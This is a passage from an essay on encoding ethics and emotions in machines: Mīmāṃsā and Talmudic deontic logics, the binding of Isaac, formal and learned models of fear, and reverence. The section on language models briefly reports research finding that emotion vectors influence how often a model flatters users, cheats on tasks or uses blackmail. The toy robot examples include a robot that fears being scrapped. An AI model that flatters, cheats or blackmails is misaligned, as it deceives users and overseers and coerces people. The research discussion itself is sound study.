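- **What a task presupposes.** If accomplishing one task presupposes accomplishing another, a duty to do the one is also a duty to do the other: (□(A → B) ∧ O(A|D)) → O(B|D).
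- **The half-hen.** Nobody can be obliged to use one thing at the same time for two purposes that exclude each other: □(B → ¬A) → ¬(O(A|D) ∧ O(B|D)).
- **Equivalent conditions.** If two conditions always hold together, a duty under one is a duty under the other: (□(B ↔ D) ∧ O(A|B)) → O(A|D).

The principle about what a task presupposes is the inheritance principle again, so it again leads to Ross's paradox about the letter. But no axiom combines two duties into one.

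Ciabattoni and colleagues took even their classical logic from the tradition. The philosopher Jayanta wrote that when two statements contradict each other, denying one establishes the other, which licenses proof by contradiction. They also tested the axioms against a principle they hadn't used. Mīmāṃsā authors held that every prescription must promote an action, and no action can bring about a contradiction. The axioms imply, consistent with this principle, that no contradiction is ever obligatory.

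The logic's proof search always finishes, but the known upper bound on its running time is exponential, so a robot using it might wait a very long time for an answer.

### The Śyena rite

The Śyena is a one-day ritual in which the sacrificer offers a drink called Soma, and it is supposed to kill his enemy. The Vedas prescribe it for anyone who desires to harm an enemy, but they also forbid harming any living being.

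Let *h* stand for "the person harms a living being", *e* for "he harms his enemy", *y* for "he performs the Śyena" and *d* for "he desires to harm his enemy". In standard deontic logic, the two commands produce a contradiction as soon as anybody has the desire. In bMDL the derivation begins in the same way:

1. O(¬h|⊤) (the ban on harm, with the empty condition)
2. O(y|d) (the prescription)
3. □(y → e) (the Śyena harms the enemy)
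4. □(e → h) (harming an enemy is harming a living being)
5. □(y → h) (from 3 and 4)
6. O(h|d) (from 2 and 5, by what a task presupposes)

Line 6 is startling because it means that someone who desires to harm his enemy ought to harm a living being. But it doesn't contradict line 1, because the half-hen principle excludes conflicting duties only under the same condition, and these two duties have different conditions. To get a contradiction, we would need O(¬h|d). The only axiom that transfers a duty to a new condition requires the two conditions to be necessarily equivalent, so *d* would have to be necessarily true. Since people can lack the desire, we can't derive O(¬h|d) this way.

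Ciabattoni and colleagues also used a model to prove consistency. The assumptions allow four patterns of conduct, each with or without the desire, giving eight states.

| What the person does | Without the desire | With the desire |
|---|---|---|
| Harms nobody | Breaks neither command | Breaks the prescription |
| Harms someone, but not an enemy | Breaks the ban | Breaks both |
| Harms an enemy without the Śyena | Breaks the ban | Breaks both |
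| Performs the Śyena | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |

A person can satisfy both commands, but only by not wanting to harm an enemy. This matches the solution of Prabhākara, a Mīmāṃsā philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that a prescription is about what has to be done without stating that it has to be done, a remark that at least one modern scholar dismissed as meaningless. The remark makes sense in the model, where the Śyena is obligatory for certain people but nothing in the Vedas pushes anyone to become one of them.

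The solution creates a problem for a machine. Line 6 and the half-hen principle together imply ¬O(¬h|d), so a program using the proof would output that a man with this desire has no duty, given the desire, to refrain from harm. Yet all the Mīmāṃsā authors agreed that nobody should perform the Śyena.

Ciabattoni and colleagues treat their four assumptions as true in every state. If a programmer enters "this man desires to harm his enemy" in the same way, *d* becomes necessary and the contradiction appears. A program therefore has to store facts about the case separately from those assumptions.

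They suggest that extensions of the logic might suit a self-driving car that can't avoid harming someone. The Śyena does give an instruction for people who will transgress anyway. But bMDL doesn't rank bad outcomes, so it can't determine which harm is the least bad. Hansson's ranking of worlds is closer to what the car needs.

### Two rival solutions

van Berkel, Ciabattoni and colleagues, in *The Gentle Murder Paradox in Sanskrit Philosophy*, compare the Śyena with Forrester's gentle murder. In their account, Prabhākara regards the desire to kill as an irreversible decision. The prescription is then a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect once the person has decided to do wrong. Treating a decision as irreversible opens the same loophole for early commitment as in Carmo and Jones's logic.

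The logic in the paper has a separate operator for prohibition, F(A|B), because Mīmāṃsā authors don't define prohibitions in terms of obligations. One of the axioms for F can't be right as printed. It implies that two acts that exclude each other can't both be forbidden under the same condition. But another axiom forbids every act that involves a forbidden one, so a ban on harm also forbids harming by day only and harming by night only. These exclude each other, so any prohibition leads to a contradiction. The first axiom should instead rule out forbidding two acts when the agent can't avoid doing one of them. The models in the paper already satisfy this condition, so the paper's solutions still hold.

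Kumārila, roughly a contemporary of Prabhākara, thought that a rite like the Śyena is elective. The Vedas present it as a guaranteed method for people who want its result, but not performing it is no offence. Van Berkel and colleagues write this as E(y|d), where no axiom connects E with obligation or prohibition. A man who wants to kill can therefore do right by harming nobody.

Kumārila's version also lets the designer add F(h|d), a ban addressed directly to those who desire harm. This ban is consistent with E(y|d) but would contradict Prabhākara's O(y|d). Kumārila's version looks safer for a machine because a bad goal never makes a harmful act obligatory.

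Maṇḍana, about a century later, reduced all commands to statements about means. An act is obligatory if it guarantees a reduction in bad karma, forbidden if it guarantees an increase, and elective if it guarantees some other result. The agent must also be able to do the act and to refrain from it. With this definition, the ban on harm does apply to people who desire to kill:

1. Whoever does harm accumulates bad karma (the ban).
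2. Whoever performs the Śyena causes a death, and causing a death is harm.
3. So whoever desires to kill and performs the Śyena accumulates bad karma.
4. So the Śyena is forbidden to those who desire to kill.

The Śyena rite is an effective means of killing, so in Maṇḍana's logic it is both elective and forbidden. He resolves this conflict by arguing that bad karma is incommensurably worse than any benefit is good, so no rational person would perform the rite. This is lexical priority, an ordering in which no amount of a lower good can outweigh any loss of a higher one.

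But the logic has no operator for desire or preference, so it doesn't include the ordering. A program could prove that the rite works and that it is forbidden, and somebody would still have to add a rule for choosing whether to perform it. Maṇḍana's reduction also gives up the principle about what a task presupposes. Giving it up blocks Ross's paradox, but it also prevents the machine from deriving a duty to take the steps that an obligatory rite requires.

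### How much interpretation the logic does

All these logics require a good deal of interpretation before anything can be encoded. In the Śyena case, only the prescription and the ban are translations from Sanskrit. Van Berkel and colleagues derived the other two statements, that the Śyena causes a death and that causing a death is harm, from arguments in Mīmāṃsā texts. The conflict depends on these two statements because the Śyena is violent only in its result, not in its performance. An interpreter who counted only violence in the performance as harm would remove one of these statements, and with it the conflict.

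Ciabattoni and colleagues considered about 200 *nyāyas*, about 50 of which concern duties, but their axioms cover only a few. One of the remaining principles is that the Vedas prevail over other authoritative texts. To encode it, the logic would need a way to handle conflicts between authorities. Another is that the agent of a duty must be the person the prescription identifies, which seems to require quantifiers ("for everyone who...") that bMDL doesn't have.

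Under this last principle, a prescription addressed to people who want rain or heaven probably does not address a robot, which wants neither. The robot's owner can order it to do what the text prescribes for humans, but its duty then comes from the owner.

### Obligation and prohibition in the Talmud

Abraham, Gabbay and Schild (2011), in *Obligations and prohibitions in Talmudic deontic logic*, also found that they needed separate operators, so they write O<sub>T</sub> for Talmudic obligation and F<sub>T</sub> for Talmudic prohibition and define neither in terms of the other. "You ought to rest" and "you are forbidden not to rest" are equivalent in standard deontic logic, but not in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. There, fulfilling a biblical obligation brings a reward, whereas violating a biblical prohibition brings a sanction.

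They base the system on intuitionistic logic, in which refuting the denial of a statement doesn't prove the statement. So ¬¬O<sub>T</sub>A is weaker than O<sub>T</sub>A, and they use it to represent a recommendation. They decided against a separate operator for explicit permission because, as they read the Bible, God gives only obligations and prohibitions.

One of their examples is a ruling about a lost handkerchief. Let *r* stand for "the finder tries to return it".

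1. If the handkerchief has a monogram, its owner will come back for it. The finder has a duty, O<sub>T</sub>r.
2. If the owner has given up looking, the finder has no legal duty. But the Talmud still recommends trying to return it, so the formula is ¬¬O<sub>T</sub>r.
3. In classical logic, ¬¬O<sub>T</sub>r would imply O<sub>T</sub>r, and the recommendation would become a duty.
4. In intuitionistic logic this step is invalid, so the recommendation remains a recommendation.

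A programmer has to represent "the finder has no legal duty" as the absence of a proof of O<sub>T</sub>r rather than as a formula, because the obvious translation, ¬O<sub>T</sub>r, contradicts ¬¬O<sub>T</sub>r.

Norms in the Talmud can still conflict, and Ciabattoni and colleagues write that this logic resolves conflicts with a mechanism outside the logic itself. One of the Talmud's own rules for resolving them is that a positive commandment overrides a prohibition. In the translation published by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, the rabbis infer this rule from the wording of the ban on mixing wool and linen. The Bible bans the mixture in one verse and commands tassels on garments in the next. If wool tassels on a linen garment are the only way to fulfil the commandment, the wearer may mix the two.

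A program could store the principle that an obligation overrides a prohibition as a defeasible rule, but the rule would need exceptions. The Talmud immediately asks whether an obligation also overrides a prohibition that carries *karet*, the penalty of being "cut off" by God. The type of norm doesn't settle every conflict, so the program also has to record the penalty for breaking each prohibition.

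Abraham, Gabbay and Schild also attach a history to each situation. The label (−b), (+c), (−a) records that someone broke norm *b*, obeyed *c* and then broke *a*. They use 613 labelled operators, the traditional number of commandments. A household robot could keep its log of violations in the same way. The history also helps when a machine revises its premises. If it drops a premise to fit one report and a later report contradicts that report, it can look up the dropped premise and restore it.

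### Abraham and Isaac

In Genesis, God tells Abraham to offer his son Isaac as a burnt offering. Abraham binds Isaac and takes the knife, and an angel stops him. Let *k* stand for "Abraham kills Isaac".

1. O¬k (premise: nobody ought to kill an innocent child)
2. Ck (premise: God commands it)
3. Ck → Ok (the authority of God's commands)
4. Ok (modus ponens, from 2 and 3)
5. ¬O¬k (no conflict, from 4)

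Line 5 contradicts line 1. It also implies that killing Isaac is permissible, which a robot built on the logicist plan has to prove before it acts. If the robot stopped searching once it had this proof, it would not find the contradiction. Its designers therefore have to check the code for consistency before the robot uses any proof from it.

A strict divine command theorist would accept line 1 only if God had also commanded ¬k. That makes matters worse, because the conflict is then between two divine commands. There are several ways out:

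| Exit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Make God's command an exception to the ban | Anyone who can enter a command into the program can authorise a killing |
| Deny that God gave the command | The machine judges commands by a moral standard from elsewhere |
| Deny that all God's commands bind | The machine needs another principle to tell which ones do |
| Reread the command so that it doesn't require a death | Almost any command becomes open to a milder reading |
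| Accept both duties and drop the no-conflict axiom | Abraham gets no guidance, and the logic has to block deontic explosion |
| Make the duty to kill conditional on the command | The ban gives way once God has spoken |

One way out of the dilemma is to reinterpret the command. In a traditional Jewish reading, God told Abraham only to bring Isaac up the mountain and did not command him to kill Isaac. But Abraham evidently understood the command differently when he took the knife.

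Conditional duties work less well here than for the Śyena. The duty not to kill, O(¬k|⊤), and the duty to kill if God commands it, O(k|Ck), are consistent in bMDL, but they imply that Abraham has no duty, given the command, to spare his son. Someone who wants to kill can satisfy both Vedic commands by giving up the desire, but Abraham could avoid breaking a duty only if God had never spoken, which he cannot control. In Maṇḍana's logic, the ban applies in every possible circumstance and no act can be both obligatory and forbidden in the same circumstance, so the contradiction returns.

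Kant denied that the command came from God. He thought Abraham could be certain that he ought not to kill his son, but not that the voice was God's. This seems the right choice for a machine, because a machine never receives C*k* directly, only a report of it from a text or a person. Kumārila made a similar point about scripture, arguing that reliable transmission is worthless if the source is unreliable, as with "a chain of truthful blind people transmitting information concerning colours". A believer could object that a machine built this way would reject any shocking command, even a genuine one, and so could never do what Abraham did.

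The angel who stops Abraham tells him, "now I know that you fear God". None of the formulas above can express that fear. The Mīmāṃsā and Talmudic logics have operators for obligation and prohibition, and some also cover elective rites, bad karma or recommendations, but none has an operator for worship or awe. A robot that took the knife at one command and put it down at the next would satisfy the same formulas as Abraham, whether or not it feared anything.

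## Encoding fear

To represent Abraham's fear, a program needs operators for what an agent believes and wants, as well as for what it ought to do. Logicians who encode fear usually start from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which an emotion arises from an agent's evaluation of its situation. Computer scientists mostly use the OCC model, published in 1988 by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who wanted an account that an AI system could reason with.

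The OCC model sorts 22 types of emotion by what the agent evaluates. Pride and reproach are evaluations of actions against standards, while love and hate are evaluations of objects. Joy, distress, hope and fear are evaluations of events by how desirable their consequences are. Someone who feels fear is "displeased about the prospect of an undesirable event".

In this theory, people fear events, not persons or things. A programmer encoding "Abraham fears God" therefore has to decide what Abraham fears will happen. The theory doesn't cover anxiety about nothing in particular.

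### Fear as expectation and aversion

Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, define 20 of the 22 emotions in a logic of possible worlds. Bel φ means that the agent has no doubt that φ, Prob φ that it thinks φ likelier than not, and Des φ that φ is desirable for it. The definitions that matter here are:

- **Expectation:** Expect φ = Prob φ ∧ ¬Bel φ
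- **Hope:** Hope φ = Expect φ ∧ Des φ
- **Fear:** Fear φ = Expect φ ∧ Des ¬φ
- **Distress:** Distress φ = Bel φ ∧ Des ¬φ

For example, an employee who expects to lose his job is afraid if he wants to keep it, but not if he is about to resign anyway. If he was afraid and then keeps the job, the logic implies that he feels relief.

The definition of expectation is too narrow for fear. Under this definition, a patient who thinks she has a 30% chance of dying in an operation doesn't fear death, because she thinks survival is more likely. Adam and colleagues prove that the definition also rules out hoping for something and fearing its opposite at the same time, yet people in hospital waiting rooms often do both. It also implies that a prisoner who is certain he will hang tomorrow feels distress but not fear.

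The axioms also imply fears that nobody has, much as standard deontic logic implies that someone who must post a letter must post it or burn it. Let *z* stand for "the owner scraps the robot" and *l* for "the hall lamp is on".

1. Prob z, ¬Bel z and Des ¬z (the robot fears that its owner will scrap it)
2. Bel l (the robot believes that the lamp is on)
3. Prob (z ∧ l) (from 1 and 2, because a likely event and a certain one are likely together)
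4. ¬Bel (z ∧ l) (from 1, because believing both would include believing *z*)
5. Des ¬(z ∧ l) (from 1, because whatever follows from something desirable is desirable)
6. Fear (z ∧ l) (from 3, 4 and 5)

The robot now fears that its owner will scrap it while the lamp is on. A planner that considered only this fear could prevent the feared event by switching off the lamp.

One possible repair comes from the logic of happiness and sadness in *If You're Happy, Then You Know It* (Azimipour and Naumov, 2021), which requires that someone who is sad about φ prefers every world without φ to every world with it. If we add this condition to fear, line 6 no longer follows, because being scrapped in the dark is no better than being scrapped in the light. But the condition is too strict. An employee who fears losing his job would have to prefer every world in which he keeps it, even one in which his house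 burns down, to every world in which he loses it. The comparison should probably cover only worlds that are otherwise alike, and "otherwise alike" would then need a definition.

### Fear for a plan

In *A Formal Model of Emotions*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer write fear as fear(π, ¬κ), where π is a plan and κ is the goal it is meant to achieve. In their approach, fear presupposes hope. An agent hopes for κ through π if it is committed to π as a way of reaching κ, and it fears ¬κ if it also believes that π may fail.

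Hope and fear can therefore occur together, which is useful for a machine. Steunebrink and colleagues suggest that an agent might look for a new plan when its fear of failure exceeds its hope of success. This rule would make no sense in Adam and colleagues' logic, where the agent never has both at once.

But suppose a man is trapped in a cellar that is filling with water. He thinks he will probably drown and can't think of anything to do about it. Since he has no plan, no formula of the form fear(π, ¬κ) is true of him. We could count "wait for rescue" as a plan, but he may have given up hope of rescue.

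| Person | Fear as expectation and aversion | Fear for a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicant who expects a rejection | Afraid | Afraid |
| Patient who puts her risk of death at 30% | Hopeful, not afraid | Afraid |
| Man in the cellar, without a plan | Afraid | Not afraid |
| Prisoner certain that he will hang | Distressed, not afraid | Not afraid |

Neither definition covers the prisoner. Helpless terror is clearly fear, so the plan-based definition can't be right for people. It is more reasonable as a rule for when a robot should replan, since a robot with no plan has nothing to revise.

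### How strong the fear is

A graded definition avoids the cut-offs at 50% and at certainty. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (Belkaid and Sabouret, 2014) gives beliefs a degree from 0 to 1 and desires a degree from −1 to 1. A belief's degree is the proportion of the worlds the agent considers possible in which the belief is true. An agent fears an event if it believes to some degree that the event will happen and its desire for the event is negative. The intensity of the fear depends on both degrees.

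The simplest way to combine strength of belief and strength of aversion is to multiply them. OCC also has a threshold, which the agent's mood can raise or lower. Steunebrink and colleagues explain that the intensity is whatever is left after subtracting the threshold, or zero if nothing is left. Suppose a robot with an invented threshold of 0.06 is carrying hot soup past a toddler.

| Feared event | Belief | Aversion | Product | Intensity |
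|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup scalds the toddler | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Soup stains the carpet | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

This robot fears for the carpet but not for the toddler. Adam and colleagues' definition gives the same results, because only the stain is more likely than not. Lowering the aversion to stains to 0.02 would rank the toddler above the carpet, but the robot still wouldn't fear for the toddler, because 0.05 is below the threshold.

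OCC itself weights the factors and adds them instead of multiplying them. With weights of one half, the toddler scores 0.525 and the carpet 0.4, which is the right order. However, an event the robot considers impossible would score 0.5 if its aversion were 1, so the robot would fear it more than a likely stain. Multiplying, with a much lower threshold for injuries than for stains, seems better, although the designer must rank harms beforehand.

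Steunebrink and colleagues also make emotions fade. An emotion's intensity falls along an S-shaped curve and reaches zero after twice the emotion's half-life. A fear with a half-life of ten seconds would therefore last twenty seconds, unless the danger were still present and triggered it again.

### What fear has to do

A program could compute these intensities without letting them affect its behaviour. Adam and colleagues deliberately encode only what triggers an emotion and leave its effects to other work. Those effects are central to the psychologist Nico Frijda's theory, in which an evaluation can postpone or interrupt what the agent is doing and prepare it for a different kind of action. Basic emotions differ in the kind of action they prepare the agent for.

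A formula should therefore count as encoding fear only if it changes how the agent behaves. This sketch, which isn't a published system, gives it three effects:

- **Attention:** if the fear of φ is above zero, the agent looks for evidence about φ before it does other checks.
- **Interruption:** if the current plan makes φ likelier, the agent suspends the plan.
- **Avoidance:** the agent then prefers plans that make φ less likely.

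Suppose the soup robot's threshold for injuries is 0.01, so its fear of scalding the toddler is 0.04. It points its camera at the toddler, stops, and looks for another route. Going round the sofa reduces the chance of an accident from 0.05 to 0.005. The product is now below the threshold, so the fear ends and the robot continues.

A planner that compared the expected harm of every route could avoid danger without fear, but a robot in a busy kitchen can't compare every route, so fear is useful to it. In *The logical structure of emotions*, Steunebrink (2010) argues that emotions help agents with limited resources by focusing attention on what matters and cutting off unpromising lines of reasoning. Dastani and Lorini make a similar case in *A logic of emotions* and include coping, which is what an agent does in response to an emotion.

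In related work by Adam and Longin, an agent may cope with an emotion by changing its intentions or its beliefs. A frightened soup robot could reduce its fear by going round the sofa, but it could also do so by wrongly deciding that the toddler isn't there. To prevent the second response, its designers should let it revise its beliefs only on the basis of evidence.

### Learned fear

A machine can also learn something like fear without a logical definition. Zachary Lipton and colleagues noticed in 2016 that reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and reward, can forget dangers they have learned to avoid. As the program improves, it meets fewer disasters, so its recent experience contains fewer examples of them and it starts making the old mistakes again.

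Their remedy, which they called intrinsic fear, was to train an additional network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It learned from situations shortly before past catastrophes and situations from safe periods. During learning, the program multiplies this probability by a fixed penalty and subtracts the result from the value of an action. If an action is worth 10, the danger is 0.3 and the penalty is 20, the value falls to 4. Programs with this addition solved toy problems on which ordinary learners kept failing, and did better on several Atari games.

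The calculation again multiplies belief by aversion, with the penalty as the aversion. But the programmer decides which events count as catastrophes, and the danger estimate is a single number that doesn't identify what is about to go wrong. *Hope and Fear in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, instead computes hope and fear from the best and worst courses of events the agent anticipates. The agents, tried in games such as Pacman, can therefore report which event caused the fear. This is closer to appraisal theory, in which every fear is about something.

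### Fear-like representations in language models

At least one large language model has internal patterns that correspond to fear, although nobody wrote a definition of fear into it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, including "afraid", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character feeling that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left a vector for each emotion, which is a list of numbers describing a direction in the model's activity.

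The "afraid" vector makes words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely. To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that imply an emotion without naming it. The message for fear came from someone whose phone was almost dead while an intruder tried to break in. In another test, they changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and the activity along the emotion vectors changed with it.

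They then tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. They also report that the emotion vectors influence how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or uses blackmail.

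In these experiments, changing the vectors changed the model's choices, which is good evidence that they do more than reflect vocabulary. But they differ from Fear φ in the formulas above, which belongs to a particular agent and is about a particular event. The "afraid" vector can be active because a user or a character in a story is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors don't by themselves track any one person's emotional state, including the assistant's, though the model may be able to reconstruct it from earlier parts of the conversation. The model also wrote the stories, so the vectors may partly reflect how it writes about fear. The results concern one model, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it feels anything.

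### Fear of punishment and fear of doing wrong

Christian theologians distinguish between two kinds of fear of God. In Thomas Aquinas's terms, servile fear is fear of punishment, while filial fear is fear of committing a fault, as a child might fear offending a parent. Augustine compared the first to an unfaithful wife's fear that her husband will come home, and the second to a faithful wife's fear that her husband will leave.

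Adam and colleagues' definition can't represent either kind of fear when the fear deters the agent. A robot that keeps off the prayer mat for fear that its owner would scrap it doesn't expect to be scrapped, because it keeps off. The definition therefore implies that the robot isn't afraid. The robot fears what would happen if it drove onto the mat. Their logic has an operator for what will be true after an action, but the operator can't express this fear, because anything counts as true after an action that the agent isn't going to perform.

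We therefore need a conditional operator. Let Prob(A|B) mean that the agent thinks A likelier than not, supposing B. As before, *s* means that the robot drives onto the mat and *z* that its owner scraps it. Let *w* stand for "the robot wrongs the person who prays there". The two fears then differ only in the feared event:

- **Fear of punishment:** Prob(z|s) ∧ Des ¬z
- **Fear of doing wrong:** Prob(w|s) ∧ Des ¬w

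The formulas use Prob instead of Expect because the robot may be certain that driving onto the mat would be wrong.

One can test which fear restrains a robot by removing the punishment and checking whether the restraint remains. If the owner promises never to scrap the robot, and the robot believes it, Prob(z|s) becomes false. A robot that feared only punishment then has no reason to keep off, but one that feared doing wrong still does.

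Staying off the prayer mat doesn't prove that the robot fears doing wrong, since a robot with a no-go area on its map would stay off too. A reverse test separates these cases. Suppose the person who prays has bought a new mat and given the old one to the dog, but the owner still threatens to scrap any robot that drives onto the old mat.

| What keeps the robot off the mat | Punishment removed, act still wrong | Punishment kept, act no longer wrong |
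|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | Drives over it | Keeps off |
| Fear of doing wrong | Keeps off | Drives over it |
| No-go area on its map | Keeps off | Keeps off |

Many agents have both fears, and then the result depends on how strong the temptation is. Suppose driving over the mat saves time worth 0.2 to the robot, and each fear has a strength of 0.15. Together, the fears keep the robot off the mat. Without the punishment, the remaining 0.15 isn't enough, so the robot drives over the mat even though it fears doing wrong. Repeating the test with a temptation of 0.1 would reveal that fear.

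The test also depends on what the robot believes, because fear of punishment will still keep it off if it suspects that the owner's promise is a trick. In a logic program, the designer can delete the premise about punishment and check whether the robot still derives a reason to keep off. This is much harder with a learned system. A reinforcement learner that has stopped learning will go on avoiding whatever its trainers penalised, even after they remove the penalty. It could therefore pass the first test out of something closer to habit than to fear of doing wrong.

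Fear of doing wrong also isn't safe in itself, because its effect depends on what the agent believes is wrong. In Genesis, God doesn't threaten Abraham with punishment, so filial fear seems to fit him better than servile fear. The same formula would give Abraham a reason to kill his son if the wrong he feared was disobeying God, and a reason to refuse if it was killing an innocent child.

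## Encoding reverence

An agent that fears wronging something must already take that thing to matter, but the formula for fear of doing wrong doesn't include the reason it matters. Suppose archivists who keep a sacred scroll want their robot to revere it, not merely avoid damaging it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what reverence is, so the programmer must first decide what to encode.

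### Respect and awe

Kant's word *Achtung* is now usually translated into English as "respect", but it used to be translated as "reverence", according to PhilPapers, an index of philosophy. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes respect as the awareness of a worth that infringes on one's self-love. For example, a merchant who respected the moral law would keep his prices fair even when cheating would earn him more.

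Kant adds that we can want the effect of an action but can't respect it, because respect is for what governs the will, not what it produces. This is awkward for the usual planning program, which compares actions only by their effects.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), most philosophers now start from Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect and appraisal respect. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact about an object its proper weight when deciding what to do, while appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's character. You can show a judge recognition respect by rising when she enters the courtroom, even if you think she is dishonest. Recognition respect is easier to encode because it concerns how an agent deliberates, and its objects can include laws, nature and dangerous things as well as people.

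Critics object that Darwall's distinction leaves out awe. Joel Feinberg, borrowing Kant's vocabulary, separated three attitudes. *Respekt* is the wary attitude a woodworker has towards a power tool. In *observantia*, we acknowledge that someone has a rightful claim on us. *Reverentia* is an awe that comes over us in the presence of something extraordinary and both humbles and uplifts us. The Encyclopedia argues that nobody can have a duty to feel *reverentia*, since nobody can feel it at will. The archivists therefore can't create reverence by putting O in front of "the robot reveres the scroll". They can oblige the robot to behave in certain ways, but a programmer would have to build in the attitude.

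Psychologists came late to awe. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt's complaint that few theories of emotion even listed it. Keltner and Haidt (2003), in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion*, proposed that every clear case involves two appraisals:

- **Vastness:** the thing seems much larger than oneself.
- **Need for accommodation:** the experience doesn't fit into one's existing mental structures.

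The John Templeton Foundation illustrates vastness with the edge of the Pacific and a lecture on black holes, so vastness may be physical or conceptual. Keltner and Haidt add that threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural each give awe a different flavour, so awe at a saint need not involve fear as awe at a hurricane does.

The philosopher Paul Woodruff treats reverence as a virtue, or settled trait of character. He defines it as a well-developed capacity to feel awe, respect and shame when these are the right feelings to have. The Christian Science Monitor's *A portrait of reverence* quotes him as saying that people usually feel awe at something transcendent, respect for other people, and shame over their own shortcomings.

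Woodruff also restricts what a reverent person can stand in awe of. In *Reverence*, a review of Woodruff's book, Quinn (2002) lists his four conditions, at least one of which the object must meet: humans can't change or control it, human experts don't fully understand it, humans didn't create it, or it is transcendent. A pebble qualifies because no human created it, so the conditions can't be sufficient. The scroll is a harder case because people made it and could burn it. The archivists would have to say that scholars don't fully understand it, or that the real object of their reverence is something transcendent behind the text.

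### Where religious and moral reverence differ

Woodruff thinks that reverence is the same virtue with or without religion, just as courage is. Quinn agrees that a person without religion can revere the Grand Canyon, but he suspects that reverence is a family of related traits that differ between cultures rather than a single virtue. If he is right, a definition that suits one archive may not suit another. For example, some communities might think it irreverent to touch a scroll, while others might think it irreverent to leave it unread.

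The theologian Rudolf Otto gave the best-known account of religious awe in *The Idea of the Holy* (1917). He coined the word "numinous" for the holy apart from its moral side. He described it as a mystery that terrifies and attracts people at once and makes them feel like mere creatures before it. Otto held that a teacher can evoke this feeling in others but can't convey it by defining it, which suggests that it would be hard to write as a formula.

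Otto and Kant disagree about whether the object of reverence is moral in itself. Kant's object is the moral law, so respect for it could never give anyone a reason to do wrong. Otto's numinous isn't necessarily moral, so a machine that revered it would need a separate moral check on whatever the machine took to be a divine command, as the case of Abraham showed. Both accounts involve mystery, however. Kant admits that he doesn't yet see what respect for the law rests on, although he knows what the law requires.

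They would also differ over the scroll. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant writes that respect applies only to persons, never to things. A thing such as the sea or a volcano can arouse fear, or admiration, which is closer to respect, but not respect itself. A Kantian could still require the robot to handle the scroll carefully out of respect for the people who hold it sacred. If all of those people agreed to let the robot cut the scroll up for souvenirs, a Kantian would say that the robot wronged nobody by doing so. Many believers would reply that no human has the authority to permit it. The programmer has to know which view the archivists hold before deciding whom or what the robot should fear wronging.

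### Admiration, the nearest formalisation

A limited search found no published formalisation of reverence or awe. The nearest result for awe, *I Feel Myself So Small!* (2024), concerns virtual-reality scenes that inspire awe in people. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) applies Darwall's, Kant's and other accounts of respect to machines, but it offers design advice and no logic. The gap may exist partly because the OCC model includes neither awe nor reverence.

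The model does include admiration. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) formalises it as part of virtue ethics, which holds that the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform. The paper follows Linda Zagzebski's theory of exemplars, which holds that people learn what "honesty" means much as they learn what "water" means, from examples that someone points out instead of a definition. People identify exemplars by admiring them, and then study their traits.

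The definition uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, the logic of the double-effect program. Without the references to time, it runs:

admires(a, b, α) ↔ Θ(a) ∧ **B**(a, a ≠ b ∧ happens(b, α) ∧ ν(α) > 0)

Agent *a* admires *b*'s action α if *a* responds with pleasure, written Θ, and believes that *b* is someone else, that *b* did α, and that α was good on balance. The function ν measures this balance by adding the value of the states the action starts and subtracting the value of those it ends, at every moment up to a chosen horizon. If a neighbour returns a lost wallet, for example, ν adds the value of the owner having it again and subtracts the value of whatever the neighbour gave up.

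The learning then takes three steps:

1. If *b*'s actions trigger *a*'s admiration often enough, *b* becomes an exemplar for *a*.
2. From several situations in which *b* does the same type of action, *a* forms a general rule. "Honest with Jack" and "honest with Jill" become "honest with everyone".
3. Whenever the general situation occurs, *a* does that type of action too.

Govindarajulu and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated marketplace. A seller truthfully describes a new item and an old one. An observer learns a rule of honesty by watching the seller, then answers truthfully when someone asks about a third item. The prover took 3.6 seconds to produce the answer.

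The demonstration tests the learning more than the admiration, because the programmers told the observer that the seller was an exemplar. The rule the observer learned is also weaker than honesty. As printed, it makes the observer state what it believes when doing so has positive value, so it would give the observer no reason to admit a damaging truth. The definitions also don't connect the trait the learner copies to the actions it admired, so a robot that admired an archivist for her honesty would also copy unrelated habits, such as leaving coffee on the desk.

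Their definition of a virtue has a similar gap. The text defines a virtue as a trait that enough virtuous agents have, but the printed formula doesn't require those agents to be virtuous, so any common bad habit would qualify.

An earlier version, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), also requires that the action have no bad effects. This rules out admiring a surgeon whose cure hurt the patient. The later definition allows that admiration, but it also allows admiration for an act that ruins one person if others gain slightly more than that person loses.

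Admiration in this sense is a poor substitute for reverence because it is a response to somebody's actions, and a scroll cannot act. It also depends on a calculation of benefit, so it is close to appraisal respect. The archivists need something closer to recognition respect, in which the scroll limits what the robot may do before it calculates anything.

### A candidate definition

The following definition isn't a published system. It combines parts of the accounts above with tools from earlier sections. The robot reveres *x*, here the scroll, if all five conditions hold:

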